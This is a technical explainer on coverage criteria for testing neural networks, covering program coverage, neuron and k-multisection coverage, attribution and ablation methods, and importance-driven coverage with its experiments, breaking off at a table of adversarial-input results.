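# Importance-driven and causally weighted coverage criteria for neural networks

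## Test coverage in programs and in neural networks

Importance-driven and causally weighted coverage criteria measure how thoroughly a set of tests has exercised a neural network. They count only the parts of the network that contribute to its decisions, or give those parts more weight. The idea of coverage comes from software engineering, where testers record which parts of a program their tests have run and treat the parts that never ran as still needing tests. Researchers began applying the idea to neural networks in 2017, and much of the debate since then has been about what in a network should correspond to the parts of a program.

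A test suite is the set of inputs on which testers run a system. A coverage criterion lists the items that a test suite should exercise, called coverage items, and scores the share that it has exercised. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) defines such criteria in two forms. As a stopping rule, a criterion takes a program, its specification and a test suite and returns true or false. As a measurement, it returns a number from 0 to 1. Setting a threshold, such as 0.9, turns a measurement into a stopping rule. Neither form depends on whether the program's outputs are correct, so a test suite can score 1 on a program that fails every test, and testers still have to check the outputs against the specification.

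### Statements, branches and paths

The standard model of a program for this purpose is its control flow graph. Each node is a block of statements that always run one after another, and each edge is a possible transfer of control from one block to another. Every run of the program follows one path through the graph from entry to exit.

Statement coverage is the fraction of a program's statements that at least one test executes. Branch coverage is the fraction of decision outcomes that the tests exercise. An if-statement has two outcomes, true and false, and the definition in NIST's *Decision or branch coverage* requires a test set to evaluate each branch both ways. Path coverage is the fraction of complete entry-to-exit paths that the tests follow. Full path coverage implies full branch coverage, which in turn implies full statement coverage because tests that follow every edge of the control-flow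 graph also visit every node.

*Structural Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, compares test suites on a C function of 18 statements that decodes text from web forms. A suite of three strings executes 17 of the statements, for a statement coverage of 0.94. A single longer string, with a plus sign, a valid character code and an invalid one, executes all 18, so a smaller suite can have higher coverage. The chapter then deletes the statement that copies ordinary characters to the output. A suite with no ordinary characters still executes every remaining statement, so it doesn't expose the omission. But its branch coverage is only 7 out of 8, because it never takes the branch where the deleted statement should be.

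Programs usually have far more paths than branches. For example, a program might have 20 if-statements in a row, with independent conditions and no else parts. A test that makes every condition true runs every statement, and adding a test that makes every condition false covers all 40 branch outcomes. But because the conditions are independent, the program has 2^20 = 1,048,576 paths. Covering them all at one test per second would take about twelve days, and with 40 if-statements it would take about 35,000 years.

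The extra paths can contain faults that the two tests miss. Suppose that the third if-statement in the program sets a divisor to zero, the seventeenth sets it back to one, and the last line divides by it. The all-true test passes because the seventeenth statement resets the divisor before the division, and the all-false test passes because the divisor never changes. Together the tests achieve 100% branch coverage, but the program crashes whenever the third condition is true and the seventeenth is false, which happens on a quarter of its paths.

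A loop that can repeat any number of times gives a program an unbounded number of paths. Some paths are also infeasible, meaning that no input can follow them. For example, if one statement raises a negative number to 0 and the next lowers any number above 10 to 10, no input triggers both. Stricter criteria tend to include more infeasible items, and as Zhu and colleagues note, no algorithm can decide in general whether a given statement is reachable. Testers can limit the number of paths by requiring only a set of independent ones, from which adding and subtracting edge counts yields all the others. For n if-statements in a row, this set has n + 1 paths, or 21 in the example above. *Structural Testing* still concludes that stringent path criteria are seldom worth the effort, and aviation standards instead use MC/DC, a refinement of branch coverage.

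### What a score shows about bugs

A low coverage score is reliable evidence of a gap in testing. A test cannot reveal a fault in a statement it never runs, so the tests could not have found any faults in the code they did not execute.

A high score is much weaker evidence. *Structural Testing* supposes that a programmer typed 6 instead of 16 in the line of the decoding function that multiplies a digit by 16. Any test in which that digit is 0 executes the faulty line and still gets the correct result. Code coverage also cannot detect missing code. If the specification says that the function should skip control characters and the programmer forgot, the program has no statement or branch for that requirement, so a suite can achieve full coverage without testing it.

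Zhu and colleagues recount that Goodenough and Gerhart, in the mid-1970s, looked for criteria such that any program that passed an adequate test suite would be free of errors. It soon turned out that no computable criterion could meet their conditions. Since then coverage has served mainly as a heuristic for deciding where to test next, and its exact relation to the reliability of the finished program was still unclear when Zhu and colleagues wrote.

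### From code to activations

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. In a fully connected network, the simplest kind, a neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, the strength of that connection, and adds up the results, usually with a constant. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights of 2 and −1 and no constant outputs 2 for inputs of 3 and 4, and 0 for inputs of 1 and 4. A neuron's output for a given network input is called its activation on that input. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed during testing. In a feed-forward network, data flows in one direction, from the input layer through the hidden layers to the output layer, which in an image classifier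 has one score for each class.

Such a network performs the same multiplications and additions on every input. Its code has almost no branches, so code coverage reaches its maximum immediately. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on fifteen networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of the Python code in all fifteen. The activations do differ between inputs, so *DeepXplore* proposed counting those instead.

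Their measure, neuron coverage, is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one test. For a test suite T and a set of neurons N:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x" here, but the accompanying text and results require "for some". On the same ten inputs that executed all of the code, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 stayed below 34% for every network, and it was 0.3% for ResNet50, a large image classifier. Pei and colleagues also found some evidence that the activations reflect the content of the input. In a 268-neuron network that classifies handwritten digits, each image activated about 84 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46.

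The score depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a toy network of six neurons tested on one input. At a threshold of 0, four of the six neurons count as covered, for a score of 0.67. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves only one covered and lowers the score to 0.17.

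A single threshold is also crude, since a neuron that has once exceeded it yields no further items however differently it behaves on other inputs. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed a finer measure, k-multisection neuron coverage. They run the training data through the network, note the lowest and highest activation of each neuron, and cut that range into k equal sections. Each section is a coverage item:

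KMNC(T, k) = (number of sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

If a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, then three tests with activations of 1, 1.5 and 7 reach two of its five sections. An activation of 12 reaches none because it lies outside the range. Ma and colleagues treat such values as corner cases and measure them with separate criteria. A single test lands in at most one section per neuron, so it can never score above 1/k. *DeepGini* (2019), a paper on choosing which tests to run first, points out that most tests land in one section of every neuron. Almost all single tests therefore get the same score, so the measure can compare test suites but is nearly useless for ranking individual inputs.

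Neuron coverage has since entered ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2022). *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, sorts the uses of coverage into judging a test suite, generating new inputs that raise the coverage score, and selecting the inputs most worth labelling by hand. The work on generating inputs assumes that a suite that covers more of the network's behaviour is more likely to find its errors.

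### Active neurons that do not affect the decision

Counting activations has a weakness, because a neuron can be active without affecting the network's decision. Suppose a classifier chooses between "cat" and "dog", and one neuron in its last hidden layer has an activation of 5 and a weight of 1 to each class. It adds 5 to both scores, so it doesn't change the choice. A second neuron in that layer has an activation of only 0.4, but a weight of 3 to "cat" and −3 to "dog". It shifts the gap between the scores by 2.4, which may be enough to decide the outcome. At a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage counts the first neuron as covered but not the second.

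Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) began their criterion in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* from the objection that neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage consider only activation values, regardless of what a neuron contributes to the final decision. An active neuron that raises the network's confidence in a wrong class counts the same as one that supports the right class. Ordinary programs have a milder form of this problem when a test executes a statement whose result is never used. The problem is much more pervasive in networks because every neuron computes a value on every input, and only the later weights determine how much of that value reaches the output.

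Studies have also found that neuron coverage is a poor guide to faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and defect detection in only 2 of 64 experimental results. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that coverage criteria were of little use for revealing errors in language models.

That does not settle whether a better choice of coverage items would do better, and "coverage" leaves a good deal open to choose. Ren and colleagues give a general formula that separates the choices. A criterion divides a network f into a set U of units, records some value for each unit while the test suite D runs, and passes that value through a scoring function φ:

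coverage(f, D) = Σ φ(f(unit, D)) / |U|, summed over the units in U

Any coverage criterion involves three separate choices: which components to include, what to count about them, and how to turn the count into a score.

| Criterion | Which components count | What about them counts | How the count becomes a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | Every decision in the code | The outcomes, true and false, that occurred | Share of all outcomes |
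| Neuron coverage | Every neuron | The highest activation on any test | 1 if above the threshold, otherwise 0, then the average |
| k-multisection coverage | Every neuron | The sections of the training range that the tests reached | Share of the k sections, then the average |

Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage differ in what they record and how they score it, but both include every neuron and give each the same weight in the average. Gerasimou and colleagues criticize this equal treatment. A criterion can address the criticism by counting only the neurons that contribute to decisions, or by counting all of them and weighting each by its contribution. Both approaches require a measure of contribution, such as relevance, which divides the output score among the neurons, or ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation to see whether the output changes.

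## How to measure whether a neuron matters to a decision

Researchers score a neuron's contribution to a decision in two main ways. Attribution estimates the contribution from the network's weights and activations without changing them. Intervention changes the neuron's activation during a run and compares the new output with the original one. Intervention is more direct, but it is slower because it usually tests one neuron at a time, while attribution can score every neuron at once.

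The number of passes through the network measures how much computation a method needs. A forward pass computes the output from an input. A backward pass starts at an output score and works back through the layers, computing a value for every neuron.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the network's output score among its neurons. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed it to show which pixels of an image had led to a classification. The method starts from the score of the chosen class and gives each neuron in the layer below a share, called its relevance, in proportion to what that neuron added to the score. It then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, and so on down to the input. The relevance of neuron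 i is

R_i = Σ_j [a_i w_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j))] × R_j

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i, w_ij is the weight of its connection to neuron j in the next layer, and z_j is the total input to neuron j, including any constant. The small number ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose the last hidden layer has three neurons with activations of 2, 1 and 4, and their weights to the chosen class are 1, 3 and 0. They add 2, 3 and 0 to the class's score, so the score is 5. With ε at zero, their relevances equal these contributions. The second neuron contributes the most even though it is the least active, and the third, which is the most active, contributes nothing because its weight is 0.

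The relevances in each layer add up to the output score, a property called conservation:

f(x) = Σ R (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R (input layer)

In practice, a neuron's constant takes a share of the relevance, which Gerasimou and colleagues redistribute over the neuron's inputs. The ε term absorbs a little more relevance.

Suppose the neuron with a relevance of 3 has an activation of 1 because two neurons below it added 3 and −2. Without ε, the rule gives those two neurons relevances of 9 and −6, which sum to 3. The negative value marks a neuron that worked against the decision. When the inputs to a neuron nearly cancel, the shares can become much larger than the relevance being divided, and a larger ε reduces them. With ε at 0.5, the shares are 6 and −4, so one of the three units of relevance is lost.

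Conservation alone does not determine the scores. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and one of their alternatives treats positive and negative contributions separately. If that rule gives negative contributions no weight, the two neurons above get 3 and 0. The same neuron can have a relevance of 9, 6 or 3, so a coverage criterion that selects neurons by relevance depends on the choice of rule.

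LRP takes one forward and one backward pass per input, regardless of the number of neurons. Gerasimou and colleagues add up each neuron's relevance scores over a dataset to rank the neurons.

### Gradients

A neuron's gradient is the rate at which the output score changes when its activation changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a score called gradient times activation:

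score_i = a_i × ∂f/∂a_i

Gradient times activation also takes one forward and one backward pass. In the three-neuron example, the gradients are the weights, so the scores are again 2, 3 and 0. In a network of ReLU neurons, LRP with ε at zero gives the same scores as gradient times activation, because an active ReLU neuron passes its input on unchanged and an inactive one passes back neither relevance nor gradient. The two methods give different scores when ε is larger or when the network contains other operations.

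Both methods can fail when the output saturates, meaning that it has levelled off around the current input. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) illustrates this with the function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0, even though lowering x to 0 would lower the output to 0. The LRP rule above also gives x a score of 0 unless it redistributes the constant's share. A neuron can therefore appear irrelevant because there is more than enough evidence for the decision.

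Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed this problem with integrated gradients. Their method picks a baseline x′, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. The scores of all inputs always add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. For a hidden neuron, researchers average its gradient along the same line and multiply by the change in its activation between the two ends.

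Implementations approximate the integral in steps, often around ten, and each step needs its own forward and backward pass. The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel gets a score of 0, even if it matters to the decision.

Attribution scores can add up to the right total and still be wrong individually. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on BERT, an early language model, after fine-tuning it to classify text. The study masked one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and compared the change in the output with the attribution scores. The scores from integrated gradients had a mean correlation with the measured effects of −0.05 on SST, a set of short movie reviews, and 0.00 on the longer reviews of the IMDB dataset.

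### Ablation

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation and rerunning the rest of the network. The replacement is usually zero, the neuron's average over many inputs, or its value on another input. The neuron's score is the resulting change in the output. Testing n neurons one by one takes n forward passes in addition to the original run, and no backward pass. The language models in Li and Subramani (2026), *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons in their MLP blocks, the parts made of fully connected layers. Ablating each neuron once would take hundreds of thousands of passes for a single prompt.

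A neuron's measured importance can depend on the value that replaces its activation. Suppose the activation stays between 9.8 and 10.2 on every input, and the neuron's weight to the output is 1. Replacing the activation with zero lowers the score by about 10, so the neuron looks crucial. Replacing it with the average, 10, changes the score by at most 0.2. Ablation to zero measures how much the network relies on the neuron's whole activation, while ablation to the average measures only how much it relies on the activation's deviation from the average on this input.

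This neuron also never takes the value zero. Setting it to zero therefore gives later layers a combination of activations that did not occur in training, and the output may change for that reason alone. You et al. acknowledge a similar risk in masking tokens. A value from another real input is more realistic, but it may still combine with the other activations in a way that no input produces.

Removing any large group of components tends to damage a network, so an accuracy drop should be compared with the drop from removing other components. Li and Subramani selected important components for each of six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice questions, and ablated them together. As a control, they ablated random sets of the same size and composition. On most tasks, the selected attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens) and MLP blocks mattered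 more than the random ones. But ablating the components selected for a task lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating those selected for the other tasks, or 5.4 points more with a different selection method. A component can therefore matter to a decision because the network relies on it for nearly all decisions.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

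Activation patching is an ablation that takes its replacement values from a second, carefully chosen input. In a common test for language models, the original prompt might be "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", which the model should complete with "Anna". The second prompt swaps the names, so the right answer becomes "Tom". Researchers run the second prompt, save its activations, and copy one of them into a run on the original prompt. They measure the effect on a quantity L, here the score for "Anna" minus the score for "Tom":

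c(n) = L(original run with n set to its value on the second prompt) − L(original run)

If L is 4 in the original run and 1 after the patch, the component's effect is −3. Researchers then average the effect over many pairs of prompts.

The choice of pair determines what the test can detect. Both prompts above need a name to complete them, so a component that only detects that a name is needed has the same activation in both, and patching it changes nothing. Patching finds the components that distinguish Anna from Tom in this sentence. Testing n components with one pair takes n + 2 forward passes, one for each prompt and one for each patch.

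Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together. It multiplies the difference between a component's two activations by the gradient of L in the original run:

ĉ(n) = (n(second prompt) − n(original prompt)) × ∂L/∂n

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, and it equals the true effect if L is linear between the two activation values. Otherwise, the estimate can be far off. For example, if L follows the saturating function F above and a patch lowers the activation from 2 to 0, the true effect is −1 but the estimate is 0. Computing the estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass for any number of components.

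### Redundancy and self-repair

Testing neurons one at a time can miss redundancy. Suppose the output is max(a, b), and two neurons supply a = 1 and b = 1. Removing either neuron leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of 0, but removing both lowers the output to 0. Gradient-based scores can miss redundancy too. If b is 0.9 instead, gradient times activation gives a score of 1 to the neuron that supplies a and 0 to the other, although removing the first lowers the output by only 0.1.

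Single ablations can also overstate contributions. You et al. use the function x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, whose output is 24. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24, so the three scores add up to 72, three times the output. Scores from single ablations therefore do not divide an output into parts the way LRP does.

Language models also compensate for ablated parts, a behaviour called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers of a language model and found that another layer could make up for part of the loss. A small change in the output after ablation may therefore mean either that the layer did little or that another layer compensated for its loss. On a Boolean logic task, Li and Subramani found that the same components had high attribution scores on most examples, but ablating them did little more harm than ablating random ones. Redundancy could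 explain this, but so could inaccurate scores.

Discarding every neuron with a small ablation effect would be risky for coverage. In the max(a, b) example, this rule discards both neurons, but on another input, where b is 0, the neuron that supplies a determines the output by itself.

A complete account of how much a neuron matters to a decision would require testing every combination of neurons. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes 2ⁿ forward passes for n components. For 20 neurons, that is 1,048,576 passes, as many as there are paths through a program with 20 independent if-statements.

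Arora and colleagues instead learn an ordering of the components by training. Each training step draws a random number k, largely preserves the activations of the k highest-scoring components, and moves the others towards their values on a second prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because each step changes many components together, the scores can reflect how components combine. On a public benchmark for locating important components, the method scored 5.6, and the next-best method scored 1.95. But it learns one ordering for a whole task, over many training steps, while a coverage criterion may need a separate score for each test.

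### LRP in language models

Most current language models are transformers, which contain operations that the original LRP rules do not handle well. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values from different tokens. The values and the weights that multiply them both depend on the input, so it is unclear how to divide relevance between them. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also did not pass relevance through the MLP blocks.

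Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for the missing operations. Where the network multiplies two quantities, each gets half of the relevance. An activation function with one input and one output passes all of the relevance through. For softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, they use a linear approximation that assigns part of the relevance to a hidden constant, because softmax gives nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero. The method takes about as much computation as an ordinary backward pass.

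The half-and-half rule makes relevance depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. show this with the product of 2, 3 and 4. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the relevances are 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they are 12, 6 and 6. The function and the effect of removing each input are the same in both cases. AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79 between two small attention networks that computed the same function in different orders.

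An older variant called CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the values. On SST, its scores had a mean correlation of 0.52 with the effects of masking single tokens, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On IMDB the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. AttnLRP did slightly better on SST in a test that masks tokens cumulatively in order of relevance, so the ranking of methods depends partly on the test. These figures are all for input tokens, and a method could do better or worse on hidden neurons.

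*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applies LRP to internal components. Its method, relevance patching, keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP, so it takes the same three passes. Among other changes, it treats the scaling factor in normalisation layers as a constant. These layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, are one reason attribution patching fails on the residual stream, the running sum to which every transformer layer adds its output.

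They tested both methods on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Tom and Anna. The table gives each method's correlation with activation patching for four of their eight models, rounded to two decimals. Attribution patching is listed first and relevance patching second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
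| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Relevance patching agreed better with activation patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small. But agreement was weakest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, where the highest correlation was 0.62. The evidence comes from a single task. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also summed the scores over the dimensions of each activation vector, so the correlations do not show how well the method ranks individual neurons.

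Li and Subramani compared relevance patching with a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients. The two methods' scores for attention heads and MLP blocks had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36. For the same task, the sets of components the methods selected had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical sets. The integrated-gradients version selected sets for two different tasks that overlapped more, at 0.56. Changing the attribution method can therefore change the list of important components more than changing the task does.

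### Which scores are causal

Relevance alone does not establish the causal relationship between neurons and a system's behaviour, though Gerasimou and colleagues write that it helps to determine it. Relevance is calculated by dividing up the output of a completed run, without testing what the network would have done with a different activation. In a purely linear network, the relevance of an input equals the effect of setting it to zero. In other networks, LRP and gradient scores are estimates of causal effects and can be badly wrong.

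*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is another example of exact arithmetic that is not a causal test. It splits each internal vector of a transformer into parts and carries the parts forward through the layers, holding the attention weights and MLP activations fixed. The parts always add up to the original vector. But a real intervention would also change the attention weights and MLP activations, and the calculation leaves those changes out.

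Ablation and activation patching justify the word "causal" because they measure the effect of changing a component. Their results are specific to the input, replacement value and output measure used. If ablating a neuron changes nothing, the network did not need that neuron on that input, possibly because other neurons can take over its role.

Statistical dependence between activations differs from both attribution and intervention. In the three-neuron example, the neuron with an activation of 4 has a weight of 0, so ablating it would not change the output. Its activation may still correlate strongly with the output across a dataset if it receives the same inputs as a neuron that does contribute. Causal discovery algorithms try to infer causes from recorded activations, but they need additional assumptions.

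Testers can combine the approaches by scoring all neurons with one backward pass and then ablating the hundred with the highest scores, which takes a hundred more forward passes. This would expose many neurons with inflated scores. It would still miss neurons that matter but score near zero because of saturation, since they would not be among the hundred ablated.

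## Coverage of combinations of important neurons

Gerasimou and colleagues use relevance to select a few neurons and then count the different combinations of their activations. They call the method DeepImportance and the score importance-driven coverage (IDC). Neuron coverage checks each neuron separately, whereas a coverage item in IDC is a joint state of several neurons, such as "the first is high, the second is low and the third is in the middle".

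### From relevance to a coverage score

DeepImportance begins by ranking the neurons. It runs every training input through the network, passes relevance back from the output with LRP, and adds up each neuron's relevance over the whole training set T:

total relevance of neuron n = Σ R_n(x), summed over the inputs x in T

Testers choose a layer, usually the one just before the output, and keep the m neurons in it with the highest totals. In the experiments, m was between 4 and 12.

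DeepImportance next collects each neuron's activation on every training input and groups the values with k-means, a standard algorithm that places k centres, assigns each value to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its values, and repeats the last two steps. If a neuron's activations are mostly near 0 or near 8, k-means might form one cluster around each value. The equal sections in k-multisection coverage don't depend on where the values lie, so a boundary between sections can split such a cluster.

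The number of clusters can differ between neurons. DeepImportance tries several values of k and keeps the one with the highest silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. For a training input t, let A(t) be the average distance from its activation to the others in the same cluster, and B(t) the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette score is the average over all training inputs of

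(B(t) − A(t)) / max(A(t), B(t))

Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 1, 9 and 10 on four inputs. With two clusters, {0, 1} and {9, 10}, the silhouette score is 0.89. Splitting 9 and 10 into separate clusters lowers it to 0.44, because by convention a value alone in its cluster scores 0. DeepImportance would therefore use two clusters. The silhouette score is calculated by comparing values across clusters, so every neuron gets at least two clusters, even if its activations form a single group.

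The coverage items are all the combinations that contain one cluster from each important neuron. If neuron n has k_n clusters, the number of combinations is the product of the k_n. A test lands in the combination whose centres are closest to its activations. The squared distance is a sum with one term per neuron, so finding this combination only requires finding the nearest centre for each neuron separately. For a test suite Y and a set D_m of m important neurons, the score is

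IDC(Y) = (number of combinations in which at least one test in Y lands) / Π k_n, with the product over the neurons in D_m

Ranking the neurons takes one forward and one backward pass for each training input, or 60,000 of each for the MNIST handwritten digits. Testers do this only once. The ranking and the clusters then stay fixed, so each test needs only a forward pass.

Suppose three important neurons have 2, 2 and 3 clusters. The centres are 0 and 4 for neuron A, 1 and 6 for neuron B, and 0, 3 and 8 for neuron C. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. Five tests might produce these activations:

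| Test | Activations of A, B, C | Nearest centres | New combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 5.2, 7.1 | 0, 6, 8 | Yes |
| 2 | 3.6, 1.4, 0.2 | 4, 1, 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.1, 6.3, 9.0 | 0, 6, 8 | No |
| 4 | 3.9, 5.5, 2.5 | 4, 6, 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.3, 0.8, 3.4 | 0, 1, 3 | Yes |

The tests reach 4 of the 12 combinations, for a score of 33%. They also reach all seven clusters, so a criterion that counted clusters separately would give them 100%. Similarly, tests can achieve full branch coverage of a program without full path coverage.

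### How the number of combinations limits the score

The number of combinations grows exponentially with m, much as the number of paths through a program grows with the number of if-statements. Gerasimou and colleagues found two to four clusters per neuron, and report 64 to 486 combinations for m = 6 and 4,096 to 69,984 for m = 12. The lower figure in each range corresponds to two clusters for every neuron, and 69,984 corresponds to five neurons with two clusters and seven with three.

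Including every neuron in a layer is infeasible. LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, has 84 neurons in its penultimate layer. If each neuron has two clusters, there are 2^84, or about 1.9 × 10^25, combinations to cover.

Each test lands in exactly one combination, so the size of the suite sets a ceiling on its score:

IDC(Y) ≤ |Y| / Π k_n

A suite of 10,000 tests can cover at most 14.3% of 69,984 combinations, and only if no two tests land in the same one. Even if random tests were equally likely to land in any combination, covering all 69,984 would take about 820,000 tests on average.

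The same tests can therefore look thorough or sparse depending on m. On LeNet-4, another digit classifier, the 10,000 original test images scored 58.8% at m = 6, 26.9% at m = 8, 13.5% at m = 10 and 4.5% at m = 12. Gerasimou and colleagues suggest a large m for safety-critical systems, where testers have the resources for more tests, but leave an automatic way of choosing m to future work. A target such as 80% coverage means little without m and the number of combinations. Scores for different networks are also hard to compare, because their neurons may have different numbers of clusters even at the same m.

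Some combinations may also be impossible to reach. The ranking can select two neurons that respond almost identically to every input. If each has three clusters, the formula counts nine combinations for the pair, but inputs reach only the three in which both neurons are in matching clusters. The pair's score can therefore never exceed one third. The unreachable combinations are like infeasible paths in a program. Gerasimou and colleagues suggest that combinations absent from training could represent edge cases, but a low score alone cannot show whether the missing combinations are untested edge cases or impossible to reach.

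Testers can reduce the number of items by covering combinations of fewer neurons. The survey by Guo and colleagues describes DeepCT, a criterion that takes this idea from combinatorial testing and covers combinations of t neurons in a layer. Twelve neurons with three clusters each have 531,441 full combinations. They form 66 pairs with nine combinations each, so pairwise coverage would have 594 items, and a single test covers 66 of them. But pairwise coverage can miss failures that occur only when three or more neurons are in particular states. TensorFuzz, another method in the survey, doesn't use a fixed list of items. It starts a new cluster whenever a layer's activations are far enough from those already seen, and reports the number of clusters found. That number has no upper limit and doesn't show what share of the possible behaviour remains untested.

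### Experiments with noise

Gerasimou and colleagues tested DeepImportance on five image networks. LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with over 98% accuracy. A 20-layer network classifies small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, such as dogs and cars, with 77.68% accuracy. Dave-2, an Nvidia network with about 2.1 million parameters, predicts a car's steering angle from camera images in a Udacity dataset. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have 10,000 test images each, and the Udacity dataset has 5,614.

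Their first experiment tested whether the ranking finds important neurons. They located the pixels most relevant to each decision, changed them, and measured how far the activations of the selected neurons moved. In LeNet-4, the activations of the important neurons moved an average distance of 4.79, compared with 1.09 for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. In the other four networks, the activations of the important neurons moved between 2.4 and 4.5 times as far as those of the randomly chosen ones.

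This shows that the selected neurons respond to the pixels the network relies on, but it is weaker evidence that the network relies on those neurons. Relevance is proportional to activation, so the ranking tends to select neurons with large activations, which have more room to change. A more direct test would be to ablate the selected neurons and, separately, a random set, and compare the drops in accuracy.

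The second experiment tested whether IDC can distinguish meaningful variety in a test suite from random variety. Gerasimou and colleagues made two altered copies of each test set. They added noise to the most relevant 2% of pixels in one copy (about 15 pixels in a digit image), and the same kind of noise to an equal number of randomly chosen pixels in the other. They combined each copy with the original tests and measured coverage. The table gives the average scores over five runs at m = 6.

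| Network | Original tests | With noise on random pixels | With noise on relevant pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 34.6% | 38.0% | 38.8% |
| LeNet-4 | 58.8% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| LeNet-5 | 47.0% | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 network | 29.4% | 37.9% | 39.0% |
| Dave-2 | 19.1% | 26.0% | 28.5% |

Noise on relevant pixels gave a higher IDC score than noise on random pixels in every network. The same was true at m = 8, 10 and 12, so the result held in all 20 comparisons. Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage were instead higher with noise on random pixels in all five networks. On LeNet-4, for example, k-multisection coverage was 54.4% with noise on random pixels and 50.8% with noise on relevant ones. IDC therefore responds to something that the older criteria do not capture.

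The differences are small, however. On LeNet-4 the two noisy suites differ by 1.6 percentage points, while the standard deviation across runs is 2.7. The original test set also varied by 2.7 points, although its images are the same in every run, so some of the variation must have another source, perhaps the random starting points of k-means. If the two suites' scores rise and fall together across runs, the difference between them is more reliable than the standard deviations suggest. The difference is in the same direction in all 20 comparisons, which supports this reading.

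Most of the increase over the original tests came from adding images of any kind. Adding noise to random pixels raised LeNet-4's score by 5.4 points, and placing the noise on relevant pixels raised it by only another 1.6. Both altered suites contain twice as many images as the original, so they have more chances to cover new combinations.

The experiment is also partly circular. LRP selects the important neurons, and a relevance method of the same kind selects the pixels to disturb. The result shows that the two selections agree, but the difference might be smaller if an independent method selected the pixels.

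### Adversarial inputs, layers and retraining

Gerasimou and colleagues next used four attacks to add adversarial inputs, which are images with small changes calculated to make a network err. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel in one step, following the gradient, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps. The saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few influential pixels, and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) searches for a very small change that causes an error. For comparison, the researchers also added noisy images, and the networks still classified 97.4% of these correctly. The table gives the scores at m = 6 after adding each set to the original tests.

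| Network | Original | Noise | FGSM | BIM | JSMA | C&W |
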